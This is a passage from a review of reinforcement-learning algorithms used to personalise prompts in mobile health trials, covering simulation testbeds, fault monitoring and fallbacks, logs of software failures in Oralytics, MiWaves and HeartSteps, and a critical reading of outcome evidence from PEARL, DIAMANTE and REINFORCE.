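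To check how realistic the twin was, Xu and colleagues treated a later HeartSteps trial of overweight, sedentary adults in Southern California as if it had not happened yet. They compared the twin with three simpler simulators: one that copies the most similar past records, one that resamples past records differently, and a linear model like those in earlier HeartSteps testbeds.

| Measure | Twin | Most similar records | Resampling | Linear model | Real data |
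|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real daily patterns | 8.34 | 8.62 | 10.81 | 10.17 | 8.30 |
| Error in hour-to-hour correlation | 0.071 | 0.223 | 0.145 | 0.091 | 0.023 |
| Error in length of active spells | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Variation between people in hour-to-hour correlation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| Variation between people in length of active spells | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.04 |

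Lower is better in the first three rows. The last two rows give the variation between simulated people as a fraction of the variation between real people, so 1 is ideal. The final column shows how samples of the trial's real data score against the trial itself, which is the best result to expect from a simulator.

The twin did best on every measure, though some of its leads were within the margin of error. Its advantage was smaller when the old and new populations were alike. In an earlier test with similar populations, resampling, which needs no training, produced more realistic daily patterns than the twin did.

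The twin's simulated people are still too alike, varying only about 30% as much as real ones on these two measures. If their responses to prompts also varied this little, the testbed would strongly favour full pooling, because the variance between people would be 0.3², or 9%, of its true value. At the point where a partially pooled learner should give a real person's own data a weight of 0.5, it should give a simulated person's own data a weight of only 0.08.

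Suggestions also have almost no effect in the twin. The team took a version trained on the California data and generated each participant's weeks twice, once with about 2.7 suggestions a week and once with none. The suggestions lowered weekly steps by an average of 0.02%, or roughly 12 steps. Xu and colleagues attribute this to HeartSteps itself, but acknowledge that their training method does not guarantee correct causal effects. Either way, a testbed in which suggestions do almost nothing cannot show which learner sends them best. The team could build in a larger effect, but it would then be testing learners against its own guess again. It has not yet used the twin to design a live trial.

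### Sorting faults by severity

In *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) sort faults in a running trial into three levels so that staff know which to fix first. They base the levels on their experience with Oralytics and MiWaves.

| Level | What is at risk | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants' experience or the usefulness of the data | The database fails to save a decision | Alert the developers and fix it immediately |
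| Yellow | The learner's ability to learn or personalise | The learner cannot get the current context | Alert the developers and rely on a fallback until they fix it |
| Green | The later analysis, if nobody records the fault | A crash affects some participants' decisions | Record the time, the people and decisions affected, and the repair |

A fallback can reduce a fault from red to yellow severity. If the learner crashes and the app has no other way to choose, participants get no prompts, whereas with a fallback they lose only personalisation. But no fallback can recover a probability that the database never saved, and staff can only discover that someone had too many prompts in a week after the week is over.

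Both trials set limits on the number of prompts. Oralytics flagged anyone who had been assigned a prompt at all 14 decision times in the past week, or at none of them. MiWaves flagged anyone who had received a prompt at more than 80% of the week's decision times, or at fewer than 20%. Either rule would flag a participant within a week if the learning algorithm got stuck on one action.

The MiWaves rule should also give false alarms. If every randomisation probability were exactly 0.5, chance alone would take a participant past one of the limits in about 1.3% of weeks, or about six times among 122 people over four weeks. Yet Trella and colleagues report that these checks never detected a problem in either trial. Staff may have dismissed the chance alarms, or the software may have applied the rule differently from the published description. The lack of reported problems is therefore weak evidence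 that the number of prompts was reasonable.

MiWaves also raised an alarm if a randomisation probability fell below 0.2 or above 0.8. The learner's formula can only produce values within that range, so an alarm would point to a numerical or coding error. An absurd estimate, such as a prompt adding 1,000 points to a reward that cannot exceed 3, would not trigger the alarm, because the formula would convert it to a probability of about 0.8.

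### What the app does when the learner fails

Every morning, the Oralytics server builds a schedule for the next 70 days. The phone keeps the latest one it has downloaded, which protects participants if the connection is lost.

| Part of the schedule | Decisions | How the server sets the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 | Learner, with the current context |
| Next 13 days | 26 | Learner, with a partly guessed context |
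| Remaining 56 days | 112 | Fixed at 0.5 |

For each of the next 13 days, the server assumes that the person's average brushing quality stays the same and that they did not open the app the day before. The second assumption is reasonable because opening the app would have downloaded a new schedule. If the server cannot build a normal schedule, it sets every probability to 0.5.

Randomising at 0.5 keeps the data useful for later analysis but loses some personalisation. A participant whose probability the learner had lowered to 0.2 would receive about four extra prompts in a week. That is a small burden for toothbrushing, but a fallback that ignores context would be a poor choice where a badly timed intervention could do harm.

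MiWaves has no backup schedule. If the learner does not respond, the program that coordinates the system (the backend controller) sends a prompt with probability 0.5. If an update fails, the learner keeps using its last valid model. The next day's update uses the full history, so a failed update delays learning without losing data. The same fallback would delay learning longer in LowSalt4Life 2, where the next scheduled update may be two months away.

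ADAPT's weekly update has several parts, and Liu and colleagues plan to check them separately. If one part fails, the system will keep the last validated version of that part. This preserves more of the week's learning than rejecting the whole update, but parts fitted to different weeks' data may then have to work together, so the team should test those combinations too.

A fallback also needs to keep working during the fault that triggers it. The Oralytics schedule is stored on the participant's phone, so it still works when the server is down. The MiWaves fallback runs in the backend controller, so it fails if the controller crashes along with the learner.

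Both Oralytics and MiWaves leave malformed data out of their updates, which stops a corrupted reward from distorting the model. This does little harm if the faults are random, but it can create bias if they depend on what participants do. Suppose that, with or without a prompt, people brush for 120 seconds half the time and skip brushing the other half. If annoyed participants sometimes disconnect the toothbrush, so that 20% of skipped sessions after a prompt go unrecorded, the recorded average after a prompt rises from 60 seconds to about 67. The model would then estimate that prompts add about 7 seconds of brushing when they add none.

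### Checking that the software follows the design

LowSalt4Life 2 runs its model fits on cloud servers. Gonzalez and colleagues downloaded the results, repeated the fits on local computers and compared the two. The software produced a report for every participant at each update, and a data analyst reviewed it. This was practical with about 200 updates spread over the trial, but a team that updates every night would need to automate the comparison.

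The two fits should differ slightly because Markov chain Monte Carlo uses random draws. If each fit had the equivalent of 1,000 independent draws and the true probability that a prompt helps were 0.73, the two estimates would often differ by 0.02 and occasionally by 0.04. A larger gap would suggest a software fault or a difference in the data. But the results will also agree if both computers use the same faulty data or unsuitable model.

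The team also checked whether the app sent prompts as often as the learner's probabilities implied. They sorted decisions by randomisation probability into bins of width 0.05 and calculated the share of decisions in each bin that led to a prompt. They then compared that share with the bin's midpoint, which is 77.5% for the bin from 0.75 to 0.80. In three bins, the 95% confidence interval around the observed share did not contain the midpoint. The team considered this acceptable.

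That judgement is reasonable, though the result is not perfectly reassuring. If all 19 bins between 0 and 0.95 contained data, we would expect about one to fail by chance, and three or more to fail about 7% of the time. Using bin midpoints can also cause false alarms. Because LowSalt4Life 2 caps its probabilities at 0.95, many decisions in the top bin may have a probability of exactly 0.95, while the midpoint is 0.925. With more than about 300 such decisions, a system that worked correctly would usually fail the check in that bin. Comparing the observed share with the average intended probability in each bin would avoid this.

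Gonzalez and colleagues call this a calibration check, though calibration more often means how well a model's predictions match what happens. Their check tests only whether the app sends prompts as often as the learner specifies. If the learner sets a probability of 0.9 in a context where prompts do harm, and the app then sends prompts 90% of the time, the bin passes. To test the model, the team could group decisions by the predicted chance that the participant would open the app and compare that chance with how often participants opened it.

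### Keeping a record that others can replay

After the trial, analysts may need to work out why the app sent a particular prompt. For each decision, Oralytics stored the context, the randomisation probability, the action, the model version and a random seed, a number that makes a random draw repeatable. An analyst can put the stored context into the stored model, recalculate the probability and use the seed to repeat the draw. If the probability does not match the stored one, the code or the data must have changed. If only the action differs, the fault is in the draw or a later step.

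MiWaves also stored an identifier for the exact code used for each update. Ghosh and colleagues report that, after each update in both trials, the teams recalculated the model's parameters from the stored data and compared them with the live ones.

The log has to preserve the data as they were when the learner used them. Oralytics kept the guessed context from its backup schedules separate from the true context it later used for updates. If late data overwrite a guess, as happened in one HeartSteps deployment, nobody can reconstruct the decision based on that guess.

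Separating the software components makes faults easier to contain and trace. Ghosh and colleagues recommend running the learner, the database and the backend controller in containers, which are isolated packages with their own software versions and a fixed share of memory. This makes it less likely that one component will use up memory another needs. They also recommend keeping development and testing separate from the live system, so that unfinished code cannot reach participants.

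Teams sometimes have to repair software during a trial. They can fix code that fails to follow the learner's rules, but changing the rules themselves would normally violate the registered design. In LowSalt4Life 2, the team dated each fault, recorded it as a protocol deviation (a departure from the trial's approved plan) and logged the software changes. Analysts can then identify the affected decisions and check whether excluding them changes the results. Without dates and version numbers, they might mistake the effect of a repair for a change in participants' behaviour.

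Teams cannot control every part of the system, though. The maker of a commercial activity tracker may change how the device counts steps without telling anyone, and the team could tell from its own logs only that the counts had changed.

### Faults that look normal

Crashes, missing data and impossible probabilities are easy to detect, so good safeguards can catch most of them. But safeguards could miss a bug that swaps morning and evening when the software chooses prompts, but not when it updates the model. Every context and probability would look valid, the app would send prompts at the intended rates, and replaying the logs with the same code would reproduce every decision. Someone would have to inspect the code or write a separate version to find the mistake.

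A poorly chosen reward is even harder to detect, because the software can work as designed. The LowSalt4Life 2 team plans to check after the trial whether app openings were a suitable reward. Trella and colleagues argue that researchers can validate an online learner only after the trial, since nobody knows during it which action would have been best.

Staff could watch for harm by comparing outcomes with and without prompts, but they would need months of data to detect it. Suppose Oralytics had 25 active participants at a time, so that its algorithm made 350 decisions a week about whether to send a prompt, and prompts reduced brushing by 5 seconds. With a randomisation probability of 0.5 and the team's estimate of the noise, staff would need about 14 weeks of data for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, which is longer than any one participant spends in the trial. Harm confined to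 one context would take even longer to detect.

Safeguards therefore make a complex model more acceptable when the main concern is a failed fit than when it is a fit that runs but gives wrong results. A slow model is also harder to test beforehand. A fault that affects one trial in 50 has about a 10% chance of appearing in five simulated trials, which is how many the LowSalt4Life 2 team ran in each setting for its most complex candidate. The fault is almost certain to appear in 500, which is how many the MiWaves team ran in each environment.

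## What has gone wrong in live trials

Most of the faults research teams have reported from live trials began in the software and data around the learning algorithm, not in its model. Crashes were the easiest to spot, but some less obvious faults affected far more decisions and went unnoticed until the trial was over.

### Crashes and lost connections

Oralytics has the most detailed public log. Trella and colleagues list seven faults that disrupted the learner's software between October 2023 and February 2024.

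| Dates | Fault | People affected each day | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Lost database connection | 1 | Prompts at even odds |
| 16–17 November | Learner crashed | 23 | Last schedule on the phone |
| 17 November | Lost database connection | 1 | Prompts at even odds |
| 25–30 November | App data unavailable | 1 | Data left out of updates |
| 15–16 December | App data malformed | 1 | Data left out of updates |
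| 24–25 January | Learner crashed | 24 | Last schedule on the phone |
| 21 February | Lost database connection | 5 | Prompts at even odds |

The published log puts some of the November and December dates in 2024, after the trial had ended, which must be a typing error.

These problems affected 109 participant-days, or about 2% of the trial's 5,530. The two crashes account for 94 of the 109. The team restarted the learner after each crash. Neither crash delayed the weekly update, which runs on Sundays, because both happened on other days.

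When the learner lost its database connection, it could not read some participants' context. Restarting the database restored the connection, but Trella and colleagues had not found the cause when they wrote about the problem. The connection was lost once on the second day of the November crash, so the two problems may be related.

In MiWaves, the learner and the backend controller shared one cloud computer. Twice, the computer ran so low on memory that the controller malfunctioned and the learner and its database crashed. The team added memory and set up an automatic email alert for when memory use passed a threshold. Memory ran low once more during the trial, triggering the alert, and the team added more. Because the controller serves all participants, a crash could have caused any active participant to miss a prompt.

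The learner once crashed in the middle of its daily update. It restarted with the previous day's parameters, and the next day's update succeeded.

Of all the reported crashes, these are the most likely to be related to the size of the model. By the end of MiWaves, the covariance matrix of its weights had about 8.6 million entries. At eight bytes each, one copy takes 69 megabytes, and an update may need several copies at once. The Oralytics matrix takes less than two kilobytes. Most computers can spare a few hundred megabytes, but a small rented server that also runs a controller and a database might not be able to. Ghosh and colleagues blame the shared machine, not the model. In either case, running the programs in separate containers would have protected the controller.

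Another Oralytics fault does not appear in the dated log because the learner was working properly. Staff noticed on the trial's dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled. Trella and colleagues traced this to the controller, which timed out before the learner finished making everyone's schedules and then sent some participants blank ones. The controller's developers fixed the fault the next business day, and the learner's team recorded which participants and decisions were affected.

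The schedule stored on the phone normally protects participants from a lost connection, but it could not help here if the blank schedule overwrote it. The fault could also bias the learner's estimates. If the database recorded prompts that never reached the phone, the learner would count ordinary brushing as a response to a prompt. With a tenth of recorded prompts undelivered, a true benefit of 5 seconds would be estimated as 4.5 seconds.

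### Missing, late and overwritten data

The missing app data in November also resulted from exceeding a limit. As more people enrolled, the learner sent more requests per minute than the controller allowed, and the controller began returning empty replies. The monitoring software could not read one of these replies and emailed the developers, who found a more efficient way to request the data. In December, one participant's data arrived in a format that the learner could not process, and the two teams corrected it.

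The request limit and the blank schedules both depended on how many people were in the trial at once. The Oralytics pilot, with about ten participants, was too small to reveal either problem. A test with artificial data for 25 people, about as many as were active at once in the main trial, might have caught both.

Ghosh and colleagues report that some brushing records were lost for good because the Oralytics toothbrush had no storage and could not always transmit them to the server. The brush was a commercial product, so the team could not add storage. A lost session can look like a skipped one. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found a recorded brushing in only 56% of the trial's half-day windows, and some of the other windows may have had a brushing whose record was lost.

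In one HeartSteps deployment, recent step counts sometimes arrived too late for a decision, so the learner used estimates (imputed values) instead. The software did not log these estimates and overwrote them when the real counts arrived, so the team could no longer tell which data the learner had used for those decisions.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) found this in *Did we personalize?*, an analysis done after the trial. They reran the learner 500 times for each of 91 HeartSteps participants, using the recorded contexts, to see whether it had really adapted to them or only appeared to by chance. Wherever a real step count had replaced an imputed one, the rerun learner had information that the original had lacked.

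A wrong step count can greatly change the probability of sending a suggestion. One feature in the HeartSteps model of a suggestion's benefit was whether the person's steps at that time of day had varied more than usual over the past week. Suppose an imputed count set this feature to 0 and gave a probability of 0.6, while the real count would have set it to 1 and given 0.3. An analyst recalculating the probability from the overwritten data would give a sent suggestion a weight of 3.3 instead of 1.7. Nobody can repair this error afterwards, and the number of decisions affected is unknown.

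LowSalt4Life 2 had a fault in its data collection after software updates. Gonzalez and colleagues found it through their routine checks, fixed it within days and recorded it as a protocol deviation. They do not report which data it affected or for how many people. A fault that lasted less than a week would have affected only a few observations per participant, because there were only two to four decision times a week. The learner also updated rarely, so the team had a good chance of repairing the data before the next update used them.

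The synchronisation faults in Oralytics were more serious. Gullapalli and colleagues excluded ten of the 79 participants because their devices had lost synchronisation with the trial's servers and they had received prompts outside the intended 70 days. The ten may include the seven people whose records the system had saved incorrectly, since those records were unusable and the analysis covers all the remaining 69 participants.

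The backup schedule, though meant as a safeguard, may have contributed to this, because it always covered the next 70 days, however long the person had already been in the trial. A phone that downloaded one on day 60 and then lost contact would hold prompts up to day 129. Gullapalli and colleagues don't identify the exact cause.

### Wrong person, wrong time of day

On the first day of MiWaves, staff found that some participants were fraudulent and removed them. The learner did not receive this update and kept them on its list of active participants. That list no longer matched the controller's, and some people received the treatment assignment meant for someone else. Within a day, the developers had corrected both programs, restarted the learner and added a check that updates its record of who is still taking part.

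The mix-up's early date limited the harm, because the learner had almost no data on anyone and two people's randomisation probabilities could differ only because of their contexts. Three weeks later, the same error would have given one person decisions based on another's personal weights. If the software had also recorded their rewards under the wrong names, each person's model would have learned from someone else's behaviour. A fully pooled model is less exposed to this kind of error because it has no personal weights to swap.

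Travel caused a second problem. If a MiWaves participant crossed into another time zone and missed a check-in, the controller skipped its tasks for that decision time and sent the learner an empty or duplicate reply. This happened at fewer than 3% of the trial's 7,320 decision times. The team chose not to fix the problem during the trial and left those decision times out of the updates.

Leaving out the missing data was reasonable because the fault was rare, but those data were not a random sample. These people had missed a check-in, so most of their rewards would have been low. Excluding them makes participants look slightly more engaged than they were, but it would bias the estimated effect of prompts only if prompts changed how often travellers missed check-ins.

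The empty replies also prevented the learner from updating its record of a participant's time of day, and every later value for that person was unreliable too. The developers did fix this problem within two business days, by changing the controller to include the time of day in each message. They gave the corrected learner a new version number.

An incorrect time of day still looks valid in the logs, and it does more damage in a more flexible model. MiWaves includes every interaction between its three context variables, so time of day enters four of its eight features and affects 12 of each participant's 24 weights. In Oralytics, it enters one of five features and affects 3 of the 15 weights.

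### Brushing times that never changed

The most widespread problem in Oralytics involved no software error at all. Participants gave their usual brushing times once, at the start, with separate times for weekdays and weekends. The app scheduled prompts by those times for all 70 days, whatever the toothbrush recorded. (Trella and colleagues write that prompts came an hour before the stated time, and Gullapalli and colleagues that they came at it.)

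Of the 3,319 half-day windows in which the app sent a prompt, 1,808 also had a recorded brushing. In 47.6% of these, or about 860, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. By comparison, the two crashes affected fewer than 200 decision times. When people brushed after the prompt, they did so 2.2 hours later on average, long enough for many to have forgotten the message.

The share of late prompts varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Some participants brushed close to their stated times throughout. One gradually drifted away from them, and another usually brushed much earlier than stated.

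*SigmaScheduling* reports a milder problem in the same trial. For nearly a quarter of participants, a decision time preceded 70% or fewer of their brushings; for the rest, the figure was above 70%. The two analyses cover different occasions, because *SigmaScheduling* leaves out windows in which the app sent a prompt. The disagreement about the hour may also explain some of the difference. The problem was clearly common, but its exact size is uncertain.

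Late prompts would have made the learner underestimate the benefit of a well-timed prompt. If a prompt adds 10 seconds when it comes before brushing and nothing when it comes after, and 47.6% come after, the average benefit is about 5 seconds. The learner would also send fewer prompts in contexts where people had irregular routines, even though the schedule caused the problem. A more flexible model of prompt effects would have fixed this only if its context included how far the person's actual brushing times had moved from the stated ones.

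In a follow-up trial, the Oralytics team predicts each person's brushing time and schedules the prompt earlier when the prediction is less certain. The predictions come from a Bayesian linear regression, which did better than a decision tree and a neural network in tests on the first trial's data. Among the first 20 people to finish, the scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing in 59% of cases, compared with 49% for the times participants had stated. The method did worse than the stated times for one participant with a very erratic routine.

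### Failures known mainly from theory and simulation

The arguments for a simple model rely heavily on another kind of failure, in which the model itself breaks down, but there is little evidence of this from live trials. Gonzalez and colleagues treat separation and poorly mixing chains as risks to design against, and describe no case of either from LowSalt4Life 2. In their paper on monitoring fidelity, Trella and colleagues mention numerical overflow and out-of-range probabilities as possible problems. They report that, as of spring 2024, the learner itself had caused no fault of the most severe kind in Oralytics.

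Neither MiWaves nor Oralytics found a randomisation probability outside the permitted range, but their formula prevents such values unless the code or arithmetic fails. A learner could still break down within the limits by pushing everyone's probability to 0.2 or 0.8 and keeping it there.

The Oralytics app sent a prompt in 34% of windows, well inside the limits on the prompting probability. The rate varied between participants with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, compared with about 4 points expected from chance alone over 140 decisions. The learner therefore did not settle on prompting everybody or almost nobody, although this average could hide contexts in which its probability was stuck at a limit.

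HeartSteps V2 is the clearest example from a live trial of a problem within the learning algorithm itself. Its estimate of delayed effects, which distinguished it from an ordinary bandit, was slow to react in the early pilot. The algorithm still produced usable probabilities, so it did not break down.

### How much the record can show

The published faults are not a representative sample of all faults. Crashes and unreadable replies triggered automatic emails, so teams found them within a day or so. Someone noticed the blank schedules on a dashboard. The overwritten step counts and outdated brushing times were found only in analyses after the trials, and the prompts sent outside the 70-day period do not appear in the Oralytics fault log. A badly fitted model would probably be hard to detect too, since it produces valid probabilities and triggers no alarm. Most known faults lie outside the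 model, which may partly reflect what the monitoring could detect.

The sample of trials is also narrow. Trella and colleagues cite eight other projects that used an online learner in a clinical trial of a health app, but few teams have published anything like the Oralytics log. Susan Murphy, a statistician at Harvard, co-authored all the main papers on faults in Oralytics, MiWaves and HeartSteps. Her group has reported these faults openly, but its trials share many design choices, including a preference for linear models with normal priors.

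Oralytics, MiWaves and HeartSteps all updated their weights with exact formulas rather than sampling chains, so these trials provide no evidence about how often such chains fail.

MiWaves had one step that could fail to converge, the weekly search for the variances. The software had an error code for this, and the faults that Trella and colleagues describe do not include it. But the trial ran only from March to May 2024, so it had at most about 13 of these searches. If each search had a 20% chance of failing, all 13 would still succeed about 5% of the time.

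LowSalt4Life 2 could provide much better evidence about the safety of flexible models than all the server faults on record, because it used sampling to fit a hierarchical model about 200 times. If every fit had succeeded, and each had the same independent chance of failing, that chance would probably be below 1.5%. But Gonzalez and colleagues do not report how many fits stopped with an error, how many had chains that mixed poorly, or how many the team had to run again.

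## Whether learning during the trial improves outcomes

A team that accepts the extra burden and risk of an online learner needs evidence that participants do better with it. Comparing random prompts with no prompts tests whether prompts work, and comparing a learner with random or fixed prompts tests whether adapting them helps. If a trial compares a learner with no prompts, any benefit could come from the prompts, from adapting them, or from both. Showing that a more flexible learner does better than a simpler one requires comparing the two.

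### PEARL's four groups

The largest of these trials is PEARL, which Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*. Between February and June 2024, the team enrolled 13,463 US Fitbit users who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. It randomly assigned them to four groups for 60 days.

The control group got no prompts from the study, although Fitbit's usual activity reminders continued. Everyone else got one prompt a day from the same library of about 155 messages. The messages covered six themes, such as planning and ability, and arrived at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., so there were 12 possible actions.

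In the random group, the software picked the theme and time at random. In the fixed group, it followed a rule based on participants' answers to an initial survey. The rule favoured themes that matched a person's barriers to exercise and used their preferred time of day 70% of the time. In the last group, a learning algorithm chose the theme and time. Because it had to send a prompt every day, it could learn which prompts worked best but not when not to send one.

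### A flexible model with plenty of data

PEARL's learner is a contextual bandit that predicts the reward of each action with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Trees can find interactions that nobody listed in advance. The context includes age, 20 survey answers, walking habits before the study, and the past week's steps and prompts. The reward is

r = (y − y₀) / y₀,

where y is the number of steps in the 24 hours after the prompt and y₀ is the person's usual daily count before the study. An extra 200 steps therefore earn a reward of 0.10 for someone who usually walks 2,000 and 0.04 for someone who usually walks 5,000. The learner valued gains by inactive people more highly, whereas the trial's main outcome counted every step equally.

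This model is far more flexible than the Oralytics model, which has 15 shared weights, but it also had far more data. The 3,403 people in the learner's group could supply about 204,000 daily decisions, 18 times as many as Oralytics had.

The software chose each person's prompt overnight. Once a week, the team retrained the model on all the data so far and validated it on data held back from training before releasing it. Unlike limits on randomisation probabilities, this check can catch a model that fits without an error but predicts badly. Holding back data would be harder in a small trial. The paper does not report how often a new model failed the check.

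The learner explores with an epsilon-greedy rule, which sometimes follows the model's recommendation and otherwise picks one of the 12 actions at random. Lee and colleagues define ε as the probability of a random pick and set it to 0.7 or 0.8, so 70% to 80% of picks would be random. But they also write that a lower ε leads to more exploration, which is true only if ε is the probability of following the recommendation. In that case, 20% to 30% of picks would be random.

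The learner's random picks should work as well as the prompts in the random group, so its advantage has to come from the days when it followed its model. At one month that advantage was 218 steps a day. If the learner followed its model on a quarter of days, a recommended prompt would have had to add about 870 more steps than a random one. If it did so on three quarters of days, the difference would be about 290 steps, which is more plausible.

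### What PEARL found

The table shows how much more average daily steps rose in one group than in another, compared with the month before the study. Some p-values come from an earlier version of the paper, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, which gives them more precisely.

| Comparison | One month | Two months | Primary comparison at two months |
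|---|---|---|---|
| Learner and control | 296 (p = 0.0002) | 210 (p = 0.01) | No |
| Learner and random | 218 (p = 0.005) | 147 (p = 0.08) | Yes |
| Learner and fixed | 238 (p = 0.002) | 135 (p = 0.10) | Yes |
| Random and control | 78 (p = 0.33) | 63 (p = 0.45) | Yes |
| Fixed and control | 58 (p = 0.47) | 75 (p = 0.36) | No |
| Fixed and random | −20 (p = 0.80) | 12 (p = 0.88) | Yes |

None of the four primary comparisons was significant. The learner's gain over the control group, which the abstract lists among the primary results, was not one of the comparisons the team had specified. The 95% interval for the learner's two-month advantage over random prompts runs from about −15 to 309 steps, so the advantage could have disappeared or not shrunk at all.

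Sending prompts that did not adapt had no clear benefit over sending none. Every group walked more during the study, including the control group, which gained 390 steps in the first month. The group whose prompts the learning algorithm adapted gained 676, so without a control group the effect would have looked more than twice as large.

The p-values may be too large. The published standard errors nearly match those we get by treating each person's step counts before and during the study as if they came from two different people. For the learner and random groups at two months, that calculation gives 82.6, and the published figure is 82.8. But people who walk a lot in one month tend to walk a lot in the next, which makes a change easier to detect. If the correlation between the two counts were 0.5, the standard error would be about 60, and the learner's advantages over random and fixed prompts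 would both be significant, even after correction for multiple comparisons.

The learner pooled everyone's data, which linked participants' results in a way that ordinary standard errors ignore. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their analysis of trends over time, but it applies to the main comparisons too. PEARL ran its learner only once, and a repeat might have settled on different prompts. Outside researchers cannot redo the analysis or determine what ε means, because neither the data nor the code is public.

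### Missing participants and late registration

The analysis covers 7,711 people, which is 57% of those enrolled, not the 68% printed in the paper. During the study, 1,522 people withdrew, and the team excluded another 1,511 who had too few days of step data. Most of the other 2,719 people left out had probably underestimated their walking, since the team enrolled people on their own estimates and then checked these against Fitbit records. Excluding people for their step counts before the study should not favour any group.

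Withdrawals and missing data are a bigger concern because they happened after randomisation. The analysis kept 55% of the control group, 57% of the random group and 59% of both the learner and fixed-prompt groups. The learner's gain over the control group is therefore more open to bias than its gain over random or fixed prompts.

The team registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov retrospectively. Emir-Farinas, Seneviratne and colleagues had posted a protocol, *Evaluating PEARL* (2024), on another registry, but the year alone does not show that they did so before enrolment began, so there is some doubt about when the team chose its primary comparisons. But if it had chosen them after seeing the results, it would probably have included the significant comparison.

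### What the PEARL learner may have learned

Compared with the random group, the group whose messages the learner chose received about 10% more messages about ability and 7% more afternoon messages. Participants also rated the ability messages most highly. A much simpler bandit that tracked only the average result of each action, without context, could have learned these general preferences. PEARL did not test one, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from personalisation.

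A person's pre-study walking pattern, weight and age influenced the model most. These may simply help predict how much someone will walk, whichever message they get. In the exit survey, 37% of respondents in the learner's group rated the prompts' relevance and customisation favourably, compared with 27% in the random group and 25% in the fixed group. But fewer than a third of the learner's group answered, and 11% of control respondents also gave a favourable rating, although they received no prompts.

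Lee and colleagues conclude from the fixed group's results that rules set at the start are not enough, because people's circumstances change. But this group's rule may simply have been poor. It sent the most messages about physical opportunities to exercise, and participants complained that these assumed they had pavements or stairs nearby. A fixed rule learned from an earlier group's responses to random prompts would have been a stronger comparison.

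### DIAMANTE

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos et al., 2024) also compared a learning algorithm with random message selection. The DIAMANTE trial followed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. The control group received only a weekly question about mood. The other two groups also received daily texts with feedback on their steps and encouragement to walk. The software picked these texts at random for one group. For the other, a Thompson sampling bandit chose the type of feedback, the type of encouragement and one of four times of day, using context that included previous steps and messages, age, gender and depression score.

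Over the 24 weeks, daily steps rose by an estimated 606 in the learner's group, 59 in the random group and 136 in the control group. The apparent benefit is much larger than PEARL's, but the groups started at different levels. In the fitted model, the learner's group went from 3,197 to 3,803 steps a day and the random group from 3,698 to 3,757, so the learner's group finished only 46 steps ahead. A group that starts low by chance would also tend to catch up anyway.

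Participants in the learner's group also got about 18% more messages than those in the random group. The learner left out the feedback text 6% of the time, compared with 19.5% in the random group, and the encouragement 9% of the time, compared with 24%. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of better messages from that of more messages.

DIAMANTE is weak evidence that adapting messages helps. Its analysis allowed people to have different average step counts but assumed that everyone in a group followed the same trend. If individual trends varied with a standard deviation of 10 steps per day, that variation alone would give the difference between two groups' trends a standard error of about 1.9, compared with the 0.85 implied by the published interval. The learner's advantage over random messages, 3.3 steps per day, would then no longer be significant.

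### REINFORCE

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, by Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), reports a six-month trial called REINFORCE, which enrolled 60 people with type 2 diabetes whose blood sugar was above target. All of them received electronic pill bottles that recorded when they took their medication. The 29 people in the reinforcement learning group also got a daily text. A contextual bandit chose the text's features, such as whether it stressed benefits or harms, mentioned loved ones, or reported how many days the person had taken their pills in the past week. The bandit's reward was the share of the day's doses the person took.

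Average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without them, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting for differences between the groups at the start increased the gap to 13.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The published standard deviations imply an interval of roughly −9 to 22 points for the unadjusted gap, which includes zero, so the finding depends heavily on the adjustment.

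Even if the benefit is real, it may have come simply from getting a daily text. Lauffenburger and colleagues left out a group that got generic messages, partly to test the largest effect the program might have, and they acknowledge that the trial cannot show what personalisation added.

The trial's results do offer evidence that the algorithm learned. By the end of the trial, the messages' features explained over 40% of the variation in daily adherence. But if the algorithm sends certain messages mainly to people who already take their pills reliably, those messages will predict adherence even if they have no effect. Adherence averaged 91% on days when the message reported the past week's record, compared with 76% to 81% for the other features. This difference could be due only to who received which messages.

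### Using a learner to save therapists' time

A learner can also be useful if it achieves the same outcome with fewer resources. Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, tested this in cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic pain, which helps patients change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The comparison group had standard therapy by telephone. The trial's protocol, published under the same main title, set this at ten sessions. In the other group, a learner adjusted the type and intensity of support using patients' feedback, including daily pedometer step counts.

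The trial included 278 patients with chronic back pain from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Dillard's *Study: AI-Based Treatment May Benefit Patients with Chronic Pain*. Patients treated with the learning algorithm used less therapist time and had noninferior outcomes, meaning outcomes that were not worse by more than a preset margin, Psychiatric News reported in *Artificial Intelligence May Help More Patients Access Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (2022).

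The time saved matters where therapists are scarce. But a fixed rule that shortened therapy for patients who improved early might have saved as much time, and the trial did not compare the learning algorithm with such a rule.

### Testing whether HeartSteps really personalised

All participants in the HeartSteps data that Ghosh and colleagues analysed had the learning algorithm, so the trial cannot show whether learning made people more active. They instead used resampling to test whether apparent personalisation could have arisen by chance, which was also the purpose of the later Oralytics check.

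The test uses the learning algorithm's forecast of a suggestion's benefit, minus the suggestion's estimated negative effect in the future. Ghosh and colleagues scored each person by the share of days on which this forecast was positive. They treated scores of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 as possible signs of personalisation. They also scored each context variable by how often the forecast was higher when the variable was 1 than when it was 0.

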